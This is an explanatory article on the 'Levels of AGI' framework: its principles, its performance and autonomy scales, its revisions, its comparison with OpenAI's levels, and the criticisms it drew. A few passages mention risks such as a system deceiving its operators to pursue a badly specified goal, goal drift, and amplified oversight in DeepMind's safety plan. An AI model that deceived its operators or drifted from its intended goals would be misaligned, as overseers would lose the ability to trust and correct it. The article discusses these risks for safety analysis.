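# Reception and criticism of the "Levels of AGI" framework

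## What the framework says and how the paper was revised

"Levels of AGI" is a scheme for rating artificial intelligence systems by how well they perform compared with people, and over how wide a range of tasks. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it as a preprint in November 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what the term means beyond that. The scheme replaces the usual single threshold for AGI with a series of grades.

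The eight authors are Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Noah Fiedel, Tris Warkentin, Allan Dafoe, Aleksandra Faust, Clément Farabet and Shane Legg. Morris, the lead author, directs research on human-AI interaction at the company. Legg helped popularize the term "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001. LDV's *Lessons from Commercializing AI Research* describes Farabet as a vice president of research at DeepMind who earned a doctorate at University Paris-Est and co-founded Madbits, an image-understanding startup that was sold in 2014.

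Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Levels of AGI* that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 related but different definitions. They thought this mattered because companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some researchers use it to mark the point where extreme risks begin.

### Six principles from nine definitions

The authors went through nine existing definitions, or near-definitions, and kept what they thought each one got right. They ended with six principles that any definition of AGI should meet:

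1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it.
2. Count both generality (the breadth of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. Require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, meaning tasks of managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Do not require physical tasks.
4. Ask what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
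5. Test with tasks that have ecological validity, which is to say tasks that resemble real ones people value.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not only an endpoint.

Most of these principles respond to a particular earlier definition of AGI. The focus on capabilities excludes the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text. "Levels of AGI" argues that the test mostly shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it. The same principle rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", which requires a machine to really have a mind, because scientists have no agreed way to check for one. So a system could count as AGI under this framework without being conscious or understanding anything as humans do.

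The framework requires performance as well as breadth, in reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They argued in October 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, citing the models' ability to discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and to pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues accepted that generality is crucial, but held that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough on enough tasks.

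The fourth principle contrasts with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Levels of AGI" approves of this definition for ignoring mechanism and offering a way to measure performance. But the paper objects that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. It adds that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price.

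The metacognitive requirement comes from the researchers Murray Shanahan and Gary Marcus, whose definitions stress learning and flexibility. Marcus had also proposed five concrete tests, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That test requires a robot body, and the authors disagreed with Marcus on this point. They wrote that physical skill makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI, though they allowed that a system might need a body to acquire some of the world knowledge that cognitive tasks require.

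"Levels of AGI" drew partly on Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" for ecological validity. That test gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The paper endorsed the long, realistic task but questioned profit as the sole target, since a system that pursues only money may do so in ways its makers would not want.

The sixth principle lets most of these definitions coexist as different levels on one scale. Morris and colleagues place the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig definition at Level 1 and OpenAI's at Level 4. The definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit Level 2 best. On this view, two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind.

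### The levels and the rating rule

The framework is a grid with six performance levels as rows and two categories of generality, narrow and general, as columns. Narrow covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The table gives one of the authors' examples for each cell they filled.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
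|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until 2025) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | none |
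| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold | none (the cell for artificial superintelligence) |

Mechanical Turk, one of the framework's examples, is a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, so the "general" ability there is human. SHRDLU is a rule-based program from around 1971 that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. "Levels of AGI" rates AlphaFold as better at this than the world's top scientists.

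Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, but from Level 2 upward the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. For example, a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate in English. This makes the step to Level 2 (Competent) larger than the numbering suggests. The authors did not always apply this standard. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, even though most people are not skilled at drawing.

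Level 5 covers tasks that no person can do, as well as human tasks done better, because a system that could do something no person can would by definition outperform everyone at it. The paper's speculative examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

A general system's rating is the highest level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. For example, a system that is Expert at 10% of tasks, Competent at another 30% and Emerging at the rest is rated Level 1 (Emerging), because it is Competent or better at only 40% of tasks.

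Morris and colleagues hesitated to fix the share of tasks a system must pass to be rated at a given level. In one place they write that passing the majority of a future benchmark at some level would be enough for practical purposes. A few sentences later they write that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly across tasks. A system that is Competent at 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the looser standard and an Emerging one by the stricter.

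The ambiguity did not affect the ratings they gave in September 2023. They judged ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 to be Competent at some things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks. This made all three Level 1, "Emerging AGI", a label that has also drawn objections. The leading language models therefore appear twice in the grid, as Emerging AGI and, for a subset of tasks, as Competent Narrow AI. In *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) went slightly further and credited the models with "Competent or even Expert" performance on some narrow tasks. Morris expected such unevenness to be characteristic of AGI systems.

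The authors based these placements on descriptions in the literature and their own experience with the products, not on tests, and called them approximations. They published no benchmark that could settle a disputed case. The grid is a useful record of what eight well-placed researchers thought in late 2023 rather than a measurement.

They also warned that a system may fall short of its rating in use, again citing DALL-E 2. It missed Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. In practice, they thought, it might only be Competent, because most users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work. This is slightly at odds with the fourth principle, under which systems are rated on what they could do, not what people get from them. They responded that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment, which relies on the fifth principle.

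### Why autonomy has its own scale

The same paper contains a second set of six levels, which describes how much a person leaves to the AI. The two sets are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 5 and both use the word "Expert".

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely | One risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the person does everything | none | none beyond the status quo |
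| 1: Tool | the person keeps full control and automates routine sub-tasks | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | the AI takes a substantive role when a person calls on it | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust |
| 3: Collaborator | person and AI coordinate as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | one-sided emotional attachment |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads; the person guides or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | mass job displacement |
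| 5: Agent | the AI acts fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | goals its makers did not intend |

The scales are separate because capability makes a way of working possible but does not settle whether anyone should choose it. "Levels of AGI" illustrates this with cars. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, learners will need a car with no automation, examiners will want one for driving tests, and some people will drive for pleasure. The car's ability is the same in each case, but its use differs, and the risk depends on both. Morris said that higher levels of AGI unlock new forms of interaction but do not determine them.

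The third column of the table contains predictions. In some places, general systems have a lower entry requirement than narrow ones, because a general system rated Level 1 overall may perform at Level 2 or 3 on the particular task a person wants help with. In 2024, the authors marked their example of the Agent level, autonomous personal assistants, as not yet unlocked. They also assumed that a true agent acts as its users intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them, so the level requires more than working without a human in the loop.

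The risks change as systems become more capable. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expected most harm to come from what people do with the systems, by accident or on purpose. They expected Expert AGI to cause economic disruption but also to reduce some risks, because it would make fewer simple mistakes. They placed most of the extreme scenarios, such as a system deceiving its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, at Level 4 and above. The order in which a system gains skills could also matter. One that learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be dangerous even at a modest overall level.

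### From preprint to 2025 revision

The authors have revised the paper several times, and a citation may lead to any of the versions. The revisions changed the wording around the grid but not its structure or thresholds.

The November 2023 preprint was titled *Levels of AGI: Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. In the abstract, the researchers hoped their levels would be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving. Those levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and give regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary. The comparison is loose because SAE's levels grade how much of the driving the car takes over, which is closer to the paper's autonomy scale than to its performance levels.

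An update on 5 January 2024 lists Gemini alongside ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as examples of Emerging AGI. The original preprint could not include Gemini because Google announced the model family only in December 2023.

The paper appeared in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. Its title became *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024). The new abstract is shorter and omits the driving analogy and a sentence that spelled out some of the principles, although the paper still mentions self-driving cars when it discusses autonomy. On Google's research site, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023) still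 includes the analogy because the entry pairs the conference paper's main title with the 2023 abstract.

The conference version also added the words "but not Physical" to the heading of the third principle. This is closer to a clarification than a change of substance, because physical ability was already explicitly not a prerequisite in the earlier text, and the general column already covered only non-physical tasks. But someone who read only the old heading could have missed that physical ability wasn't required.

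The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in a footnote that cites a 2025 paper on AGI safety by Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Legg and Dafoe. The threshold is still the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so "Virtuoso AGI" in older commentary and "Exceptional AGI" in newer work mean the same thing.

The 2025 revision did not change the ratings. ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 are still at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", in a passage that still gives its date of writing as September 2023. Google has since renamed Bard, and ChatGPT now runs on quite different models. The Emerging AGI rating therefore applies to the ChatGPT of 2023, even when cited from the 2025 text.

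## How labs, journalists and researchers have used the levels

People have mostly used the levels as vocabulary. Google DeepMind has used them to describe the kind of system a safety plan covers, journalists have put them in headlines, and other researchers have based their own scales on the table. This is good evidence that the terms have spread, but not that the ratings are right, because anyone can call ChatGPT an "emerging AGI" without testing it against the percentiles, and the paper did not provide a test.

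### Google DeepMind's own papers

The most substantial use of the levels is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to stop AI from seriously harming humanity. Shah and colleagues planned for systems at Level 4, Exceptional AGI. This fits the original paper's prediction that most extreme risks would appear at Level 4 and above.

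The plan covers chatbots, reasoning models and agents that use tools. It also covers systems that form concepts people don't easily understand. For these, Shah and colleagues rely on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' output. They think this could work on a system moderately more capable than its overseers, even if it would fail on a superintelligence.

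The plan only partly covers recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It covers systems that do research much as human researchers do, but defers the risks of a system that edits its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Shah and colleagues deferred superintelligence as well, because they could not yet know what new abilities it would have. They also deferred "goal drift", which could happen if a system reasoned so powerfully while in use that it revised its basic concepts, and its goals changed with them. Safety training might then stop working. They judged goal drift unlikely in the near term, partly because AI systems were still poor at picking up new skills on the fly. They cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability.

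That reason has since weakened. The research firm Forrester reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that the benchmark's third version went from unsolvable to solved in six months. Shah and colleagues advised researchers to keep watching this ability to notice when goal drift became more plausible, so by their own reasoning the exclusion is worth reconsidering.

Level 4 matters less to the plan than its prominence suggests. Shah and colleagues wrote that no single level marks where severe risk begins, because different harms depend on different capabilities, and that they used Level 4 for illustration. Decisions about safeguards against misuse depend on tests for particular dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. This seems sensible for uneven systems, since a model could be Emerging overall and still outperform 99% of skilled adults at hacking.

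Some of the plan's exclusions are unrelated to the level. Shah and colleagues excluded mistakes, where a system does harm without knowing it will, because they expected ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. They also excluded structural risks, where no single person or system is at fault, because those often need new norms or institutions. The original paper classed job displacement as a structural risk expected at Level 3, so the plan does not cover one of the main concerns it raised about Expert AGI.

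Google DeepMind does not always mean Level 4 when it writes "AGI". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the post that announced the safety paper, defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is much closer to Level 2. The post also presented "Levels of AGI" as the company's earlier account of its approach to AGI.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explicitly use "AGI" to mean Level 2, Competent AGI, which they describe as roughly the median performance of today's humans. Their description omits the framework's comparison with skilled adults. Most people cannot program, so matching the median person at programming is far easier than matching the median programmer.

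Genewein and colleagues also set a higher standard for the top of the scale. They require an artificial superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks, while Level 5 requires a system only to outperform every individual.

Shane Legg, who co-wrote "Levels of AGI", is an author of all three of these texts. They show a laboratory using its own terms somewhat loosely, and they provide little evidence about whether other laboratories have adopted those terms.

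Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggested that developers describe each model's mixture of levels in its documentation, for example in the model card, a summary published alongside the model. It is unclear whether any developer has done this. It does not seem to be standard practice, since Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, were still making the case for measuring how uneven frontier models are, and proposed "jaggedness profiles" to do so. Developers also had no agreed test for assigning a level.

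### "ChatGPT is an emerging AGI"

Early press coverage focused on one cell of the table, "emerging AGI". The technology news site The Decoder headlined its article *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*. A subheading read "On a scale of 0 to superhuman AI, ChatGPT is a 1". Both report the same rating, but the headline makes ChatGPT sound like a kind of AGI, while the subheading makes it sound far from AGI. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, likewise wrote in *AGI Defined* that the researchers considered large multimodal models to be "emerging AGI".

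The Decoder's article was more careful than its headline. It covered the nine definitions, the six principles, the autonomy levels and the need for a benchmark. But it described Level 1 as matching an untrained person on "certain tasks", when the framework requires most tasks. The difference is important because plenty of narrow software meets the looser standard.

Some early readers were enthusiastic. In *Import AI 348*, Jack Clark (2023) called the framework an AGI definition that is "actually falsifiable and useful". Clark writes the newsletter and works at Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind. Clark wrote that every AI policy project begins with the tedious job of defining terms, and that next time people might simply point to this paper. Clark also liked that the levels compare systems with human performance, which is measurable.

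The percentiles are falsifiable in principle, because others can test a claim that a model writes better than half of skilled adults. An overall rating is harder to refute because it depends on which tasks count. Without an agreed list of tasks, two people can give the same model different ratings and neither can show that the other is wrong.

In MIT Technology Review, Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, also praised the paper. According to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, he calls the concept of AGI a convenient fiction. The two views are compatible, since someone who thinks a word is vague may still welcome an attempt to define it.

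The label "emerging AGI" suggests that a chatbot is an early form of AGI that will grow into the full thing. AI researchers disagree about whether that is so, and a rating scale shouldn't prejudge the question, as this label seems to. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* described the dispute as it stood in 2024: optimists expected AGI to develop directly out of large language models as these grew and trained on more data, while skeptics expected the approach to stall before it reached human-level reasoning. The mathematics that AI systems have done in 2026 makes this form of skepticism hard to maintain, but it doesn't settle whether the same systems will become competent at nearly everything else.

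The reply is that the levels grade only what a system can do and don't predict what it or its successors will become. The narrow column supports this reading, because it also lists SHRDLU, the old toy-blocks program, as "Emerging", which doesn't imply that SHRDLU was on its way to becoming AlphaFold.

This is a good defense of the definition, but less so of the name. Readers had some reason to take the label as a forecast, since the paper's title refers to "the path to AGI" and its table caption describes the entries as "systems on the path to AGI". According to the paper, Competent AGI is also the level that best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, which implies that an "emerging AGI" is not yet an AGI in the usual sense. The paper's other name for the same cell, "Level 1 General AI", would have caused less trouble.

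Morris and colleagues do not appear to have published ratings of newer systems, which has led to some confusion about dates. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd asks where AI stands today and answers that the paper, "even in its 2025 update", rates it as emerging AGI, not competent AGI. But the update kept the ratings from September 2023, so it does not show how models from 2025 or 2026 would score.

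Later papers by some of the same people come close to updating the 2023 ratings but do not do so. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) calls the levels a first step, but the systems it profiles are hypothetical. Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original authors, Legg and Allan Dafoe, say in passing that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Since they use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, this places current models below Level 2. Their view is an informed opinion and, like the 2023 ratings, does not rest on a test.

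### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that OpenAI had its own five-level scale for tracking its progress toward software that can outperform humans. OpenAI's leaders had presented the scale at a staff meeting that month. According to Axios, they told employees that the company's systems were at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2.

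The table shows the two scales side by side, with OpenAI's levels in the wording that Bloomberg reproduced. Levels with the same number are not necessarily equivalent.

| Level | Google DeepMind: performance on most tasks | OpenAI: kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Chatbots: AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving |
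| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Superhuman: outperforms 100% of humans | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization |

Google DeepMind ranks systems by how many people they outperform and over how many tasks, while OpenAI ranks them by the most advanced kind of work they do. OpenAI's scale has no percentiles, comparison group or rule about how reliably a system must work, so an agent that books the wrong flight half the time still counts as a system that can take actions. Fortune (2024) remarked that having five tiers might make it look as though OpenAI was advancing toward AGI in a systematic, metrics-based way, but the reported definitions contain no metrics.

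Axios made a similar complaint about both companies, suggesting they might just be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another". "Human-level problem-solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI. The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, because Google DeepMind uses percentiles of skilled adults, so testers at least know whom to recruit. But it also applies to Google DeepMind until someone settles which tasks count.

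Three cases show how far the scales can differ. The placements of the agent, and of all three systems on OpenAI's scale, are judgments based on the published definitions, not ratings by either company.

| System | Google DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's levels |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 chatbot | Level 1, general | Level 1 |
| AlphaFold | Level 5, narrow | no clear place |
| A late-2026 agent that works for days and finds new proofs | probably Level 1, general, with far higher performance on some tasks | Level 4 |

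The scales agree about the chatbot, which converses and so does all that OpenAI's first level requires.

AlphaFold is easy to place on Google DeepMind's grid because the grid has a column for narrow systems, but it has no obvious place on OpenAI's scale. It cannot hold a conversation, so it fails Level 1. But biologists can use its predictions in developing drugs, so it arguably meets the definition of Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention". It would not meet The Decoder's version of Level 4, systems that "can make new inventions", because it does not do that by itself. OpenAI seems to have had general systems in mind for every level, and to have assumed that they would acquire these abilities in order.

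The late-2026 agent is the hardest case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have recently proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also report that AI systems have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check, and translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An agent with abilities like these takes actions and produces new knowledge, so it belongs at OpenAI's Level 4, or at least at Level 3 if a proof does not count as an invention.

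On Google DeepMind's scale, the same agent may still rate only Level 1, as chatbots did in 2023. Its mathematics would rate far higher, but the overall rating depends on performance across most tasks, and "not yet general enough" implies that the agent still falls short of the median skilled adult on too many of them. Someone with a different list of tasks could reasonably rate it Competent. If it is still at Level 1, that level covers both a chatbot that made elementary arithmetic mistakes and a system that settles open problems in mathematics.

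OpenAI's scale shows a new kind of ability as soon as it appears, but not whether the system may be weak elsewhere. Google DeepMind's scale reflects those weaknesses, but it may not show a breakthrough unless someone also reports the narrow ratings.

The highest levels of the two scales also differ. A system at OpenAI's Level 5 could do the work of a whole organization, which no single person can, so it would have to exceed any individual in at least some respects. Unlike a superintelligence under Google DeepMind's definition, it would not have to beat the best specialist at every task, because ordinary people can do an organization's work if they coordinate well.

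On 23 July 2024, OpenAI posted on X that it was developing levels to help the company and others track AI progress, adding, "This is a work in progress and we’ll share more soon" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2024). The five levels that Bloomberg reported are therefore best treated as a draft from mid-2024, not as a standard OpenAI has committed to.

### Misreadings and offshoots

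Axios compared the two scales and wrote that neither company's five levels mention the possibility that AI might become autonomous, meaning able to act without human direction. This is true of Google DeepMind's five performance levels, but the paper also has a separate autonomy scale that ends in fully autonomous AI. Clark and The Decoder had both described that scale in their coverage. The claim is also doubtful for OpenAI, whose third level is "systems that can take actions". OpenAI combined in one list what Google DeepMind had divided between two, which may explain why Axios overlooked the autonomy scale.

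David Krakauer (2026) misreads the framework's rating of current systems in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a study of how language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. In reviewing earlier work, Krakauer writes that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI". The first half is partly right, since the framework lists leading language models as Competent narrow AI for a subset of tasks, but it also lists them in the general column as Emerging AGI. Krakauer's wording would be defensible if "genuine" AGI began at Level 2, as many people would say it does, but it still omits the Emerging AGI rating, which made the headlines. The error does not affect Krakauer's own results, which do not use the levels.

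The framework's terms also appear elsewhere with other meanings. Forrester has its own sequence of four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days and recognizes gaps in its own knowledge. Forrester says this stage has begun to arrive. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a system effective only in a specific domain is not general, so Forrester's announcement does not mean that anyone has reached Level 2.

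Some researchers have built on the paper. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) proposes three levels inspired by the six principles in "Levels of AGI", from "Embryonic AGI", which describes the best current systems, to an "Ultimate AGI" that improves itself toward a goal without human help. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the original table and marks a route through it from Emerging to Expert AGI.

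## Arguments over its definition of AGI

Some critics discuss the levels by name, while others object to the idea of AGI itself or to any definition that uses people as the measure. "Levels of AGI" does not answer them in its revised versions, so any reply has to come from the original text or from later papers that some of its authors co-wrote.

### Only two grades of generality

The framework's grid has six grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the framework a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. They say that how general an agent is affects who should regulate it. A specialized agent may cause serious problems in its own field, but one that works across many fields can spread a fault from one to another. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is at Carnegie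 Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel is at Google DeepMind, which also developed the framework.

They propose five levels, plus a null value (G.0) for a system that cannot perform a task in any domain.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples | Column in "Levels of AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task, with no transfer to close relatives | AlphaGo | narrow |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car | narrow |
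| G.3 | several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | general |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none | general |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | none | general |

"Levels of AGI" partly answers this criticism. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, so generality is already a matter of degree. Breadth also affects the overall rating, because a general system moves from Emerging to Competent by becoming competent at more tasks. It is therefore understandable that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in a footnote, describe Levels 2 to 5 as "higher levels of generality", although these are levels of performance.

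The final rating discards most of this information. A system that is Competent at 5% of tasks and one that is Competent at 45% are both rated Emerging AGI. Developers could fix this without adding any levels by publishing the percentage alongside the rating.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality may be too few. They place ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level, G.3, although the latter could operate a computer. The next level requires most of human cognition. They also define the required performance only with phrases such as "operate successfully". Their scale describes breadth better than the "Levels of AGI" grid does, but it would need something like the grid's percentiles to be testable.

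### Which people?

Another objection is that people are a poor standard for AGI, because they differ from one another and are not general themselves. Majumdar (2026) makes both points in *The Relativity of AGI*, against "human-level" definitions as a whole. People vary in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them. Their abilities are also adapted to a fairly narrow range of problems. For example, they understand what a speaker means in context but fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

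The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them bad at long-term planning. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which was out of the question a few hundred years ago. He attributes this to accumulated knowledge and different priorities, not to greater intelligence. If he is right, ranking a machine by human percentile compares it with people in a particular society at a particular time.

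Morris and colleagues had themselves criticized Legg's earlier definition of AGI for leaving open the question "which people?". From Level 2 upward, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, one task at a time. This does not require a typical human, or any human who is good at everything. A Competent AGI would match the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation, and so on for most cognitive tasks, a combination of skills no single person has.

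The definition is a good answer to Gopnik because it works even if general intelligence does not exist as a single trait. But it makes "human-level" a misleading name for Level 2, which requires far more breadth than any individual has.

The answer to Majumdar is weaker because it depends on who counts as skilled. For programming, the group could be everyone who has taken a course or only people who do it for a living, and a model might well beat the median of one group but not the other. The paper also suggests deciding case by case whether the people in the comparison may use tools, and notes that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids.

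Below Level 2, the comparison group changes from skilled adults to "an unskilled human", so the levels don't divide up a single range of human ability. An unskilled person presumably cannot write English, so almost any coherent English text would meet the Level 1 threshold for writing. A system that writes better than 40% of fluent adults is also at Level 1. Level 1 covers nearly everything between no skill and the median skilled adult, which is a large part of why its label, "Emerging", is so uninformative.

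Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Dafoe and Legg, have since proposed using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the single comparison group. This removes the break between the levels, but it would also lower the bar for specialized skills such as programming. The proposal makes more sense for their tests, which mostly cover broad faculties such as attention and memory. But it differs from the "skilled adults" standard, so a system could reach the median under one standard but not the other.

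### Values in the table

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI can be neutral, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behavior intelligent is partly to approve of it. Any list of tasks for AGI therefore reflects a judgment about which abilities matter and what kind of technology is worth building.

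Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat "Levels of AGI" as a test case because it seems to promise little more than a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They argue that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Someone worried about human extinction would want a risk scale to track different things from someone worried about present-day harms. They also note that Morris and colleagues objected to Suleyman's money-making test partly because it might create alignment risks. Avoiding such risks was evidently one of Morris and colleagues' aims for a definition, although it is not among their six principles.

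Their other examples concern what the grid leaves out. It rates individual systems, not groups or systems at work in a social setting. It also excludes physical tasks, which privileges mental over manual work, and they call this choice unexplained. That is a little unfair, at least to the conference version, which says that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind. But a lag in robotics is a reason to expect AI to master physical tasks later, not evidence that those tasks matter less to general intelligence.

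The framework's broad view of value answers the charge that its levels reduce intelligence to paid work. Its fifth principle calls for tasks that people value socially and artistically as well as economically. "Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, partly because developing one requires perspectives from many organizations and disciplines.

Including a wider set of values does not answer the main argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already considered this reply, and they point out that preferring a wide set of values to a narrow one is itself a value judgment. A wider set also conflicts with the paper's goal of a measurable definition, since artistic and social worth are harder to quantify than wages. Consulting many disciplines would still leave out the people AI may harm, most of whom are not experts in a relevant field.

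The levels can still be useful despite these criticisms, just as doctors can measure health even though it is also a thick concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard value judgments as a flaw, and mainly ask that people make them openly and with wider participation. For the levels, that would mean publishing the reasons for including or excluding each kind of task.

### Too loose to test

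In an April 2025 TechCrunch article on Google DeepMind's AGI safety paper, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the policy research group AI Now Institute, said the term AGI is too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Morris has called the framework "a very practical, empirical definition", but Scientific American noted that it doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Morris replied that choosing the right tasks was still an active area of research.

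Majumdar gives the complaint a mathematical form. In this account, a system *A* is an AGI only relative to four things: a set of tasks *T*, a weighting *μ* that determines how much each task counts, a scoring rule *Π*, and a budget *B* of resources such as time, computing power and tools. The proof considers any system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes if the good task gets all the weight and fails if the bad one does, so whether the same system counts as an AGI depends on the weighting.

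This objection is less damaging to the levels than it sounds, because the percentiles supply much of the scoring rule and "Levels of AGI" openly leaves the tasks to a future benchmark. The paper offers something closer to a template than a finished definition. Once testers fill in the tasks, their weights and the allowed resources, they can get an answer that others can check.

Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes to the weighting can overturn a verdict. This is too strong, because the supporting theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose a rating requires competence at more than half of a list of equally weighted tasks, and a system is competent at 80%. It would lose the rating only after 30% of the list was swapped for tasks it fails, whereas a system at 52% would lose it after a 2% swap. The levels are therefore unreliable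 for borderline systems but more reliable for clear cases.

Morris and colleagues also argue that it is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But the framework requires success on most tasks, not all, so a few failures do not prove that a system has missed a level. The number needed depends on a pass mark that Morris and colleagues never set. Khlaaf's criticism therefore holds for the levels as published, though not for every test that someone might build from them.

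### A scale that belongs to a competitor

Google DeepMind builds the kind of systems that the levels rate. Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher in business administration, argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that this matters because whoever defines AGI also decides when a company can announce its arrival. Such an announcement could move share prices and trigger contracts or regulation. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones audited several definitions to see whether they could serve as public standards.

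The audit uses six criteria. Five receive a mark of high, partial or low, and the sixth is a written record of who controls the definition.

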